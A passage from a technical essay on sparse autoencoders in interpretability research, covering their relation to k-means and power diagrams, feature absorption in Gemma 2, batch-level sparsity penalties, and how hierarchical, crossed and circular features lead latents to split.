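With the bias, the encoder selects the nearer centroid, (0, 1). Without it, the encoder selects (2, 0), because a longer vector tends to produce a larger inner product. The bias corrects for this effect of length. If all the centroids had the same length, the biases would be equal and would not affect the selection.

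But the winning score also sets the activity, so an autoencoder can have the same cells as k-means and still reconstruct points differently. In the example, the activity is 0.5 at (1, 1) but changes as the point moves around the cell. Adding a large constant to every bias makes the activities nearly constant without changing the order of the scores. With 1,000 added, the scores at (1, 1) are 1,000 and 1,000.5, so the second latent still wins. If its decoder vector is (0, 0.001), the reconstruction is (0, 1.0005), almost exactly the centroid.

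Larger constants bring the reconstruction arbitrarily close to the centroid. K-means is thus a limiting case of an ordinary top-1 autoencoder, even without replacing the encoder, so an ideally trained top-1 autoencoder can do at least as well as k-means with the same number of vectors, up to an arbitrarily small difference. This argument works only if the decoder vectors can have any length. If training fixes their lengths at 1, as is common, all the centroids must be equally far from the decoder's constant.

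### Several active latents and power diagrams

The encoder selects $k$ latents for each activation, and *Beyond a Bag of Features* calls this set the activation's signature. Activations with the same signature form a cell. Because the same latents are active throughout a cell, the reconstruction there is an affine function of the activation, meaning a linear map plus a constant. The autoencoder is therefore piecewise affine, while k-means is piecewise constant because it returns the same centroid everywhere in a cell.

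To describe the shapes of these cells, Budd and colleagues use power diagrams. A power diagram gives each centroid $\mu_i$ a weight $\alpha_i$ and assigns a point to the centroid with the smallest value of

$$\|x - \mu_i\|^2 - \alpha_i.$$

Equal weights give the ordinary nearest-centroid cells, and unequal weights shift the boundaries but keep them flat. For example, on a line with centroids at 0 and 10, the boundary is at 5 if the weights are equal. Giving the first centroid an extra weight of 20 moves the boundary to 6. An extra weight of 120 moves it to 11, past the second centroid, which then lies in the first centroid's cell.

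An encoder defines a power diagram with centroids $w_i$ and weights $\alpha_i = 2b_i + \|w_i\|^2$. Substituting these gives

$$\|x - w_i\|^2 - \alpha_i = \|x\|^2 - 2(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

so the largest score always belongs to the smallest weighted distance. With the k-means biases, every weight is zero. With no biases, each weight equals the squared length of the encoder vector, which is why (2, 0) won in the example.

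A $k$-th order power diagram assigns points to cells according to which $k$ centroids, in any order, have the smallest weighted distances. Budd and colleagues prove that the cells of every TopK encoder form such a diagram, and that every such diagram comes from some TopK encoder. A TopK autoencoder with $n$ latents can have up to $\binom{n}{k}$ cells, one for each choice of $k$ latents.

Four latents with two active at a time can therefore have up to six cells. Suppose each latent uses the same vector for encoding and decoding, the four vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and there are no biases. At the point (3, 2) the scores are 3, 2, −3 and −2, so the first two latents fire and reconstruct the point exactly. A different pair of latents does this for the points in each of the other quadrants. Only four of the six cells exist here, because two opposite latents never have the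 two highest scores. K-means with four centroids would also have four cells, but it could reconstruct only one point in each cell exactly.

In this example the firing sets overlap, although the cells don't. The first latent fires in the whole right half of the plane, which covers two cells. "Cluster" can mean either a cell or a firing set when only one latent is active, because the two are then identical, but they differ when several are active, so the term has to be tied to one of them. The splits that researchers report concern the firing sets of individual latents. Adding a fifth latent to the four would raise the maximum number of cells from six to ten, so the number of cells can grow much faster than the number of latents.

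For 16,384 latents with 32 active, the maximum is more than $10^{99}$ cells, although a sample of a billion activations can occupy at most a billion of them. The autoencoder can't arrange these cells freely. Budd and colleagues show that a $k$-th order power diagram is also an ordinary power diagram, in which the centroid of each cell is the mean of its $k$ encoder vectors. With four latents and two active, the six centroids are the midpoints between pairs of encoder vectors. The mean of all four vectors is always halfway between the midpoint for latents 1 and 2 and the midpoint for latents 3 and 4, and the same holds for the other two ways of pairing the latents. Six freely chosen centroids usually lack this symmetry.

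Budd and colleagues illustrate the restriction with a regular hexagon, whose corners they say can't be the pairwise midpoints of four vectors. The restriction holds, but the example is wrong, because the pairwise midpoints of (1, √3), (1, −√3), (−2, 0) and (0, 0) are the corners of a regular hexagon.

The theorem covers only TopK autoencoders. With ReLU or JumpReLU, each latent has its own cut-off, so it fires on one side of a flat boundary regardless of the other latents' scores. This allows $n$ latents to have up to $2^n$ signatures, one for each combination of active latents.

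A description of the cells also leaves open whether the encoder selects the right latents. In k-means the nearest centroid is the best choice by definition. With several active latents, the highest scores may not belong to the best combination, because similar decoder vectors raise one another's scores. Makhzani and Frey prove that the top $k$ scores do identify the latents that generated an input if

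$$k s \le \frac{z_{\min}}{2 z_{\max}},$$

where $s$ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two decoder vectors, and $z_{\min}$ and $z_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest of the true activities. Their proof assumes that encoder and decoder share their weights. For two latents with equal activities, it requires a similarity of at most 0.25 between every pair of decoder vectors. Latents that come from the same broad latent tend to have similar decoder vectors, so this guarantee can easily fail where splitting has occurred.

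### Clustering with local principal components

Every region of a sparse autoencoder uses the same list of decoder vectors. Budd and colleagues ask how accurate a piecewise affine autoencoder could be if each region had its own affine function instead. Region $i$ may use $K_i$ numbers to describe an activation, and each number adds a penalty $\lambda$.

For a fixed division into regions, they find the best function in two steps. The best constant makes the errors in a region average to zero, which leaves only each activation's deviation from the region's mean $\bar{x}_i$ to describe. The best $K_i$ numbers for that are the deviation's coordinates along the region's top principal components, the perpendicular directions in which its activations vary most. The reconstruction is then

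$$G(x) = \bar{x}_i + \sum_{\ell=1}^{K_i} \left(\xi_\ell \cdot (x - \bar{x}_i)\right)\xi_\ell,$$

where $\xi_\ell$ is the region's $\ell$-th principal component. Using a component with variance $v$ lowers the region's average squared error by $v$ and raises the penalty by $\lambda$, so it is worth using if $v > \lambda$. With no components the formula returns the mean, and the method is k-means again.

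Suppose that a region has its mean at (10, 4), a variance of 9 in the horizontal direction and 0.25 in the vertical, and that $\lambda = 1$. Only the horizontal component is kept, because only its variance exceeds $\lambda$. The point (13, 5) becomes (13, 4), with a squared error of 1, while k-means would return (10, 4), with a squared error of 10. Mixtures of factor analysers are a related method that is trained and probabilistic.

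Given the same regions and the same number of active latents in each, this general method is at least as accurate as a sparse autoencoder, because it can use the same affine functions. However, its first number could measure one property in one region and an unrelated property in the next. A sparse autoencoder may lose accuracy, but each of its latents adds the same decoder vector in every region where it is active, so a single label can describe that latent everywhere.

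Shared vectors also keep the dictionary small. In the earlier example, a separate mean and two components for each quadrant would require four means and eight directions, while the autoencoder needs only four vectors for the same result. The theorem doesn't show that clustering with local components is better at equal dictionary size, because it doesn't hold the number of vectors fixed. Budd and colleagues leave finding the best autoencoder with shared vectors to future work.

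One can still view a sparse autoencoder's cells as flat patches, each fitted to a region of the data, as *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does. It proves that if two autoencoders both reconstruct the data well and have well-separated patches, the patches they fit to the same region must be similar.

The best number of components also varies by region, while a TopK autoencoder uses the same number of latents everywhere. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tested the effect in *Projecting Assumptions*, using five artificial clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. A TopK autoencoder explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension; for the 6-dimensional cluster, that took $k = 8$. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders used more latents on clusters with more dimensions and reached 80% for nearly all of the clusters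 across the settings tested.

### Autoencoders trained on visible clusters

Budd and colleagues also trained small TopK autoencoders on three clusters totalling 100 points in the plane. Forty points lay along a noisy horizontal line, thirty filled a square, and thirty lay along a noisy diagonal. The autoencoders had 80 latents, with either one or three active. For comparison, they ran k-means with three centroids and then extended it by adding one principal component in each cell. The autoencoders had a lower error than plain k-means but a higher one than the extended version.

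The theory doesn't predict this order for methods of such different sizes, although Budd and colleagues take it as agreement. K-means with 80 centroids would have almost one centroid per point and hardly any error. A top-1 autoencoder could also have done far better than the extended version. If its 80 decoder vectors pointed in evenly spaced directions, 4.5° apart, every point would lie within 2.25° of a ray, and the squared error would be at most about 0.005. Keeping only one component leaves an average squared error of about 0.05 in the square cluster alone, if its points are evenly spread. The result therefore reflects the solution that training found more than the limits of sparse autoencoders.

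Hindupur and colleagues studied the firing sets using two-dimensional clusters at different distances from the origin. A straight line could separate the outer clusters, but not the inner ones, from the rest of the data. They used the F1 score to measure how well a latent's firing set matched a cluster. The score is 1 if the latent fires on every point in the cluster and on no others.

| Autoencoder | Best match to an outer cluster | Best match to an inner cluster |
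|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | 1 | at most 0.5 |
| SpaDE | 1 | 1 |

The ReLU and JumpReLU latents failed to isolate the inner cluster because any half-plane that contained it also contained points from other clusters. TopK latents had more flexible firing sets, but they matched both clusters rather poorly overall. SpaDE, which Hindupur and colleagues designed for the purpose, measures the distance from an activation to learned points, as k-means does. Unlike k-means, it can activate several latents at once.

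The TopK result reflects training as well as architecture. Hindupur and colleagues describe TopK latents as separating data by angle, which fits an encoder without biases. With suitable biases, a top-1 encoder can enclose an inner cluster as k-means does, but training did not produce such a solution here. A sparse autoencoder without a distance-based encoder can therefore have latents that isolate compact clusters, but training may not find them.

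### Where trained autoencoders fall

The data can also determine whether an autoencoder learns cluster centres or additive directions. Nguyen, Wong and Hegde study both cases in *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models* (2018) with one equation, $x = Ac + \text{noise}$. If each code $c$ has a single entry equal to 1 and zeros elsewhere, the data form clusters around the columns of $A$. If the codes have several nonzero entries of varying size, the data are sparse sums of those columns. For an autoencoder whose encoder and decoder share weights, they prove that gradient descent on the reconstruction error can closely approximate the columns in either case.

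In the clustered case, the latent for the correct cluster has an inner product near 1 with the data point, and the other latents have much smaller ones. A suitable negative bias then sets the other latents to zero, and the correct latent's activity hardly varies within the cluster. The result is close to the one-hot code of k-means, although the architecture does not require the activity to be constant.

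The proof assumes that training starts near the correct columns, that these columns are nearly perpendicular, and that there is little noise and unlimited data. So the same kind of autoencoder can reach either solution when the data suit that solution. The proof doesn't show which one training would reach from a random start, or on language-model activations that mix clusters with sums.

Researchers can also make a sparse autoencoder behave more like a clustering method by using a small dictionary and allowing only a few latents to be active at once. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) does this with dictionaries of 5 to 50 latents, far fewer than the 1,536 dimensions of the activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the models it studies. It uses them to sort sentences from a model's reasoning into basic types. The paper describes the result as effectively a subspace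 clustering method, which groups points by the low-dimensional subspaces they lie near.

Most autoencoders used to study splitting are far from the k-means limit, with thousands or millions of latents and often dozens active at once. Clustering is mathematically a limiting case of a sparse autoencoder, but that doesn't show whether individual latents still act like cluster labels this far from the limit.

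## Why do broad latents give way to narrow ones?

A broad latent may give way to narrow ones because the network already had the narrow features. Bricken and colleagues' conjecture of an ideal set of features rests on this reading. On this view, the network packs many similar features into neighbouring directions, and a small dictionary has only one latent for each group. The narrow latents in a larger dictionary are then closer to the network's own features than the broad one was.

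A competing explanation is that narrow latents combine several of the network's features. The network may have one feature for the word "the" and another for writing about topology, and add both directions when both apply. A latent for "the" in topology would then represent the sum of these two features, and training would produce it because the sparsity objective favors one active latent over two. If so, enlarging the dictionary makes its latents match the network's features less closely.

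We can't settle the matter from decoder vectors alone. Suppose seven composites are each the sum of a shared direction $p$ and their own offset, where $p$ and the offsets are mutually perpendicular unit vectors. Any two composites then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and the average of all seven has a similarity of 0.94 with $p$. So the composite reading also predicts families of similar latents. It also predicts a broad latent for days of the week close to the mean of the seven day latents, as Bussmann and Leask observed. Conversely, one can write any group of similar vectors as a shared mean plus an offset for each member. The disagreement is over whether the network uses the shared part by itself.

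### The cost of a parent and a child

The saving that drives the composite reading is easy to calculate. Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1, where $p$ stands for "starts with S" and $c$ for the word "short". The child never occurs without the parent, and it is present in 20% of parent cases. The activation is therefore $p$ in 80% of these cases and $p + c$ in the other 20%. Two dictionaries, each with two latents and decoder vectors of length 1, can both reconstruct every case perfectly:

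| Decoder vectors | Activities on $p$ | Activities on $p + c$ | Average L0 | Average L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $c$ | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| $p$ and $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1, 0 | 0, 1.41 | 1.0 | 1.08 |

L1 here is the summed activity, so the second dictionary's average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.41, or about 1.08. Its penalty is lower on both measures. An encoder can also easily compute these activations. If the parent latent's encoder vector is $p - c$, its raw value is 1 on $p$ and 0 on $p + c$. The parent latent still adds the direction for "starts with S", but it now fires only on words that start with S and aren't "short".

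The code with the lower sparsity penalty is one-hot on these cases, except that the active latent's value need not be 1. K-means with centroids at $p$ and $p + c$ would divide the activations in the same way, also with zero error. Each activation is the sum of a parent and an optional child, but the sparsity penalty leads the autoencoder to encode the activations as leaf clusters, the ones at the bottom of a cluster tree, so no latent represents the parent as a whole.

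The parent latent can disappear altogether if every parent case has exactly one child. For example, every mention of a day of the week names one of seven days. A separate code represents each mention with two latents whose activities sum to 2, while a composite code uses one latent with an activity of 1.41. This split is complete, whereas in the "short" example the parent latent remains but doesn't fire on some parent cases.

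Composites, like clusters, need a separate entry for each combination of features. A small dictionary has room for few combinations, which helps explain why composites would appear as dictionaries grow. A larger dictionary may add them before it has covered all the rare features.

Suppose that one dictionary entry is free, all features have strength 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$. Using the entry for a missing feature lowers the loss by 0.90 each time that feature occurs. Using it for a pair of features that already have latents lowers the loss by 0.056 each time the pair occurs, because one latent is then active instead of two. The pair is therefore the better choice if it occurs more than about 16 times as often as the missing feature. This is consistent with the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, which had eleven latents related to San Francisco but none for about 40% of London boroughs.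 However, the eleven may not have been composites, since San Francisco may also have many features of its own.

### Absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave the hole in the parent's firing set its name and proved that it lowers the loss. Their proof uses a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 for the degree of absorption:

- The parent latent has encoder vector $p - \delta c$ and decoder vector $p$.
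- The child latent has encoder vector $c$ and decoder vector $c + \delta p$.

On $p$ alone, only the parent latent fires, with activity 1. On $p + c$, the parent latent has activity $1 - \delta$ and the child latent has activity 1, so the reconstruction is

$$(1 - \delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c.$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, but the summed activity on $p + c$ is $2 - \delta$. Increasing absorption therefore lowers the L1 penalty, and the loss is lowest when $\delta = 1$.

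In this proof the child's decoder vector grows from length 1 to length 1.41, which exaggerates the saving. With that growth, the average L1 in the example would fall from 1.2 to 1.0, whereas it falls only to 1.08 if the length stays at 1. The conclusion still holds at fixed length, because the summed activity is then $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. An L0 penalty, which counts active latents, favours only complete absorption, because both latents remain active until $\delta$ reaches 1.

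The proof compares solutions within one family and doesn't show that training finds the one with the lowest loss. Chanin and colleagues tested whether it does on artificial 50-dimensional activations built from four perpendicular features. One feature was present 25% of the time and each of the others 5%. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them. They then made one of the rarer features occur only with the common one, which gives the 20% in the example above. The latent for the common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present, and the decoder vector of the rarer feature's latent became a mixture of the two features. The two features outside the hierarchy still had correct latents.

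Real features vary in strength, and a composite latent can only add its two parts in a fixed proportion. When Chanin and colleagues varied the parent's strength, they found what they call partial absorption:

| Parent strength | Child strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

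The child latent supplied about 0.78 of the parent's direction each time, and the parent latent supplied the rest. Partial absorption also appeared when the hierarchy was imperfect. With a child that occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent's activity was 0.67 when both were present and 1.00 when the parent was alone.

Removing the L1 penalty doesn't prevent absorption. Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder that kept an average of two latents active, using 12 artificial features. Ten features were each present 15% of the time. The parent was present 40% of the time, and the child was present in 60% of those cases. Giving each feature its own latent would require an average of 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.24 = 2.14 active latents, slightly more than the limit. Absorption lowers the requirement to 1.9, and the trained autoencoder clearly showed absorption. Because the limit on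 active latents is fixed, the benefit of absorption here is better reconstruction.

### First letters in Gemma 2

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a language model by studying the first letter of words, a feature whose correct cases they could list. Gemma 2 2B can name a word's first letter when prompted with a few examples, and a linear probe, a simple classifier, can identify it from the model's activations. They compared these probes with latents from Gemma Scope, Google's published autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, using dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

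Most letters had one or two latents that clearly matched the probe, but none of the autoencoders classified first letters as well as the probes did. At low L0, the latents rarely fired on the wrong letter but missed many correct cases, while at high L0 they missed fewer cases but fired on the wrong letter more often.

One latent in layer 3 fired on words starting with S (F1 score 0.81) but not on "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. A second latent, which fired on variants of "short", fired instead. Its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but its activation was about five times as high, so it added roughly as much along that direction.

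Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero one at a time and measured how much the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to the average for the other letters. Removing the "short" latent lowered this relative score by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. When they took the probe's direction out of the "short" latent and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared. So the model uses the shared part of this latent separately from the rest, which supports the composite reading of splitting. This evidence is strong, but it covers only one feature, which people defined in advance. The test doesn't show whether latents for algebra and topology, for example, are composites too.

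Chanin and colleagues also counted such cases across hundreds of autoencoders. Among the words that the probe classifies correctly, their absorption rate is the share on which none of the main latents for the letter activate and one other latent clearly carries the letter. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including L1 and TopK autoencoders trained on other models. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and at lower L0. The measure is conservative because it ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents carry the letter together. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point the model has copied the letter to the position where it outputs its answer.

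Some splits leave no holes of this kind. In one dictionary, the letter L had separate latents for lowercase and uppercase, which together classified the letter much better than either did alone. Chanin and colleagues regard such splits as fairly harmless, since a person can easily find and combine the parts. These splits became more common at lower L0, as did the gaps in Peng and colleagues' broad latent for the letter "a".

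### A penalty on the whole batch

If sparsity causes absorption, a different way of measuring sparsity might prevent it. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes absorption to ordinary penalties treating each activation separately. An L1 penalty or a TopK limit constrains the latents active on "short" without considering which latent represented "starts with S" on other words. Nothing in the loss therefore encourages the autoencoder to use the same latent for a feature across inputs.

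Their alternative looks at a whole batch of activations. For each latent, it squares the activities across the batch, adds them up and takes the square root. For 100 parent cases from the earlier example, 20 of them with the child, the costs are:

| Code | Active latents | Summed activity | Sum of batch roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 120 | 120 | 10.0 + 4.5 = 14.5 |
| Full absorption | 100 | 108 | 8.9 + 6.3 = 15.3 |

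The batch penalty reverses the order because extra activity adds little to the square-root term of a latent that is already active on many inputs. The penalty is therefore lower when the parent's direction is left to the parent latent everywhere.

Partial absorption is harder to eliminate. In the example, the sum of batch roots is lowest, at 14.1, when the child latent has absorbed a third of the parent's direction. Beyond that point more absorption raises the penalty, but below it more absorption lowers the penalty. The turning point is lower when the parent is common and the child rare. It is about 10% for the typical parent and child in Jin and colleagues' autoencoders, and 88.1% of the 4,555 pairs they checked were past it.

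Applying the penalty to every pair of latents would also merge unrelated features. C2R therefore compares each latent only with the one whose decoder vector is most similar to its own, and multiplies the penalty by the square of that similarity. In the example, this factor is 0 for separate latents and 0.5 after full absorption, so the separate code incurs no penalty. The factor also removes the remaining incentive for partial absorption in this case.

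Jin and colleagues tested the method on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents, an average of 100 active, and five training runs per method:

| Method | Absorption rate | Latents per letter | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (batch TopK) | 0.191 | 1.096 | 0.962 |
| Decoder vectors pushed apart (OrtSAE) | 0.082 | 1.058 | 0.962 |
| C2R | 0.066 | 1.038 | 0.963 |

The prediction score measures how well the model still predicts when the reconstruction replaces the activation (1 is best). C2R cut absorption by about two-thirds without lowering this score. An architecture that builds a hierarchy into the dictionary had even less absorption (0.036) but a slightly lower prediction score (0.960).

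The effect on ordinary splitting is much less clear. The standard autoencoders already used little more than one latent per letter, so there was hardly any splitting to remove, and the confidence intervals for the two methods overlap. It is also unclear how much of the drop in absorption comes from looking across the batch. OrtSAE, which only discourages similar decoder vectors, achieved most of the drop, and its interval for absorption overlaps with that of C2R. But a version of C2R without the similarity factor still lowered absorption to 0.052, though its prediction score fell to 0.844.

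With standard training, the absorption rate was 0.147 for Llama 3 8B but only 0.007 for Qwen3 8B, and C2R lowered these rates to 0.041 and 0.002. At least for Gemma and Llama, the activations don't make this much absorption necessary, because a dictionary of the same size and L0 can support the model's predictions about equally well with much less absorption.

The sparsity gained by splitting hierarchical features can't explain every split. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) found a single yes-or-no property spread over ten or more latents with no clear meanings, which suggests that splitting can happen without a hierarchy.

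### Hierarchies made by addition

The calculation with $p$ and $c$ assumed that a child concept is its parent plus a perpendicular offset. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derive this arrangement from what a concept's direction should do. They study the last step of a language model, which turns the final activation $\ell$ into probabilities for the next token $y$:

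$$P(y \mid \ell) \propto \exp(\ell \cdot g(y)),$$

where $g(y)$ is the output vector of the token. One concept is subordinate to another if every token that belongs to the first also belongs to the second, as every mammal word is also an animal word.

Adding the "animal" direction $v$ to an activation should make animal words more likely, but it shouldn't make mammals more likely relative to birds. Otherwise the direction would mix "animal" with "mammal". Adding $\alpha v$ multiplies the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens by

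$$\exp\big(\alpha\, v \cdot (g(y_1) - g(y_2))\big).$$

This leaves the ratio between "dog" and "cat" unchanged only if $v$ is perpendicular to the difference between their output vectors. All animal words must therefore have the same inner product with $v$. Park and colleagues prove that, with a suitable origin, non-animal words have an inner product of zero with $v$.

The offset from "animal" to "mammal" only distinguishes some animals from others, so it is perpendicular to the "animal" vector. Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025), in slides on the same work, write this as

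$$\bar{\ell}_{\text{animal}} \perp \bar{\ell}_{\text{mammal}} - \bar{\ell}_{\text{animal}}.$$

The result holds in coordinates transformed so that concepts that can vary independently of each other, such as language and gender, have perpendicular directions. Park and colleagues tested the predictions on Gemma and Llama 3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning.

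*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a blog post with further tests, challenges the experiments by reporting that the same right angles appear practically everywhere, even where they shouldn't. One reason is that the words used to estimate a child concept are usually among those used for its parent. Take $N$ random vectors that are nearly perpendicular and have squared length $s$. Let the parent be the average of all $N$ and the child the average of a few of them. The parent's inner products with the child and with itself are both about $s/N$, so the difference between child and parent is nearly perpendicular to the parent, even though the vectors have no meaning.

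Park replied with new controls. When he shuffled the output vectors among the words, the right angles remained, which confirms that nested word lists can produce them. When he then estimated parent and child from separate portions of the data, only the real vectors kept their right angles. So part of the original evidence was weak, but the geometry doesn't come only from the overlap between word lists.

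This hierarchical geometry may still have a simple origin. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observe that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text, and prove that, for an idealised tree, this alone arranges word vectors from coarse to fine. In a small tree of organisms, the second principal component separates animals from plants, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found the same pattern in word2vec, a much simpler method for making word vectors, and in Gemma 2B's output vectors. On their account, the right angles are approximate and need no special mechanism for hierarchies.

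Broad distinctions thus account for more of the variance than fine ones, so a method with few directions gains most by covering the broad ones first. Nava and Wyart's result concerns principal components, and extending it to latents is a guess. If it does extend to them, small dictionaries would start with broad latents whichever interpretation of splitting is right.

Sparse autoencoders usually work on activations from earlier layers, which Park and colleagues' theory doesn't cover. Their method also handles only single-token concepts. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) presents a method that works for intermediate layers and for names such as "Babe Ruth". *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports the perpendicular offset at every layer, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.72 between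 parent and child. This makes the offset about 0.96 times as long as the parent vector, so the equal lengths in the example with $p$ and $c$ are roughly consistent with the measurement.

In such a geometry, the vector for "dog" is the sum of the "animal" vector, an offset to "mammal" and a further offset to "dog". An autoencoder could use one latent for each part, and the "animal" latent would then fire equally on every animal. Hierarchical clustering could also recover the tree exactly from the same vectors. If all the parts have length 1 and are perpendicular, the squared distance from "dog" is 2 to "cat", 4 to "eagle" and 6 to "rose". A hierarchy of concepts therefore doesn't by itself imply a code made of clusters. The sparsity penalty favors clusters, and more strongly in deeper hierarchies. The additive code for "dog" needs three latents with a summed activity of 3, while a single latent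 for "dog" needs an activity of 1.73.

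## Can splitting appear where there is no hierarchy?

A dog is a kind of mammal, so when a latent for mammals is replaced by one for dogs, the split follows a real hierarchy. But latents can also split where no concept is a kind of any other, either because activations combine several properties that vary independently or because a single property varies continuously.

The usual description of splitting covers all these cases. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* defines splitting as a case where the set of inputs that activate a broad latent is roughly the union of the sets that activate several narrower latents, with little overlap between those narrower sets. Arcs of a circle fit this definition just as well as dogs, cats and horses do.

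### Independent factors

Suppose each colour word names one of three colours, belongs to one of two languages and has one of four grammatical roles, and every combination is equally common. If each value has its own direction and a word's activation is the sum of the directions for its three values, 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 directions describe every case, while a clustering needs 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 clusters.

Let the directions be perpendicular, with length 3 for colours, 2 for languages and 1 for roles. A factor with $m$ equally common values and directions of length $a$ contributes $a^2(1 - 1/m)$ to the variance, so colour contributes 6, language 2 and role 0.75. A clustering that gets steadily finer does best to separate the factors in that order:

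| Clusters | Factors separated | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Colour | 69% |
| 6 | Colour and language | 91% |
| 24 | Colour, language and role | 100% |

These partitions form a perfect cluster tree, even though languages are not kinds of colour. Which factor the tree splits by first depends only on how far each factor moves the activation. If the language directions had length 5, the tree would split by language first and then by colour.

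*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) uses a similar example to explain a limit of clustering. Clustering separates a factor with little weight only after it has separated all the heavier factors, and it then does so separately within each combination of them.

Rumbelow also tested this on 300 prompts such as "40 (blue) red", each with a number, a colour in brackets and a different final colour. The colours were red, blue and yellow, giving six ordered pairs with 50 prompts each. Rumbelow took the final-token activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and clustered them by exemplar partitioning, in which a distance threshold sets how fine the regions are.

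At a coarse threshold there were three regions, one for each final colour. Their adjusted Rand index against the six colour pairs was 0.57, where 1 means perfect agreement and about 0 means agreement no better than chance. A perfect grouping by final colour would give the same value, because it merges the pairs two by two. At a finer threshold there were seven regions with an index of 0.99, so the seventh can have held only a few stray prompts. A separate search over thresholds found six regions, one for each pair.

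No threshold produced a region for "blue in brackets" regardless of the final colour. In a second run, with 200 prompts, yellow appeared only in brackets. The coarse clustering had one region for red and one for blue. The finer clustering had four regions, because yellow split each of these in two but had no region of its own.

At the coarse setting, the activations still encoded the bracketed colour, and only the one-hot code discarded it. With three regions, the nearest region always matched the final colour and the second nearest matched the bracketed one. The experiment is small, and its two factors aren't fully independent, since the colours in a prompt always differ. But it shows that clustering real activations can divide "red" into subgroups that aren't kinds of red.

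### Crossed factors in a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder can use the nine directions, which k-means cannot. Whether it should, by the standard of its own loss, is another matter. *Tree SAE* (2026) points out that a latent for a combination of independent features can reconstruct activations equally well with a lower L0. In the colour example, with decoder vectors of length 1, all three of these dictionaries are exact:

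| Latents | What they represent | L0 | Summed activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | One value each | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | Six colour–language pairs and four roles | 2 | 4.61 |
| 24 | One full combination each | 1 | 3.74 |

One extra latent is enough to lower L0 from 3 to 2, even though neither factor depends on the other. In the composites discussed earlier, by contrast, the child never occurs without its parent.

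Matching latents by direction would make this change look like a hierarchy. The latent for red words in French has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the old "red" latent and 0.55 with the old "French" one. At the threshold of 0.7 that Leask and colleagues used for GPT-2, it would count as a refinement of "red", the factor with the larger weight, and have no link to "French".

Training may not find these combinations. In the toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues, four latents correctly recovered four independent features, though the dictionary had no extra latents.

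### Circles

Some features may be feature manifolds, whose values form a continuous curve or surface in activation space, rather than single directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found what look like examples by clustering the decoder vectors of sparse autoencoders, reconstructing activations from one cluster of latents at a time, and plotting the results. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each lay around a circle in order.

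Larger models use such circles to calculate. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday problems, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 125 of 144 similar problems about months. Engels and colleagues then changed only the position on the circle, replacing the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about another day.

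Now suppose that activations are unit vectors spread evenly around a circle and that a dictionary has $n$ evenly spaced decoder vectors, only one of which can be active. The nearest decoder vector is at most an angle of $\pi/n$ away. With the best activity, the squared error at that angle is

$$1 - \cos^2(\pi/n) = \sin^2(\pi/n).$$

Allowing two neighbouring latents to be active removes the error entirely, but then the summed activity depends on $n$:

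| Directions | Worst squared error, one active | Average squared error, one active | Average summed activity, two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.182 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.146 | 0.050 | 1.05 |
| 16 | 0.038 | 0.013 | 1.01 |

With one active latent, each doubling eventually cuts the error to about a quarter, so dividing the arcs again always helps. With two active latents and an L1 penalty, doubling also helps, but nearly all of the gain comes from the first doubling. In both cases the circle itself doesn't change. A latent that covered a quarter of it is replaced by narrower ones, which is splitting by any of the usual measures, but the boundaries between them don't correspond to anything in the data. Rotating all the decoder vectors by the same angle would produce an equally good dictionary with different arcs.

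### More dimensions

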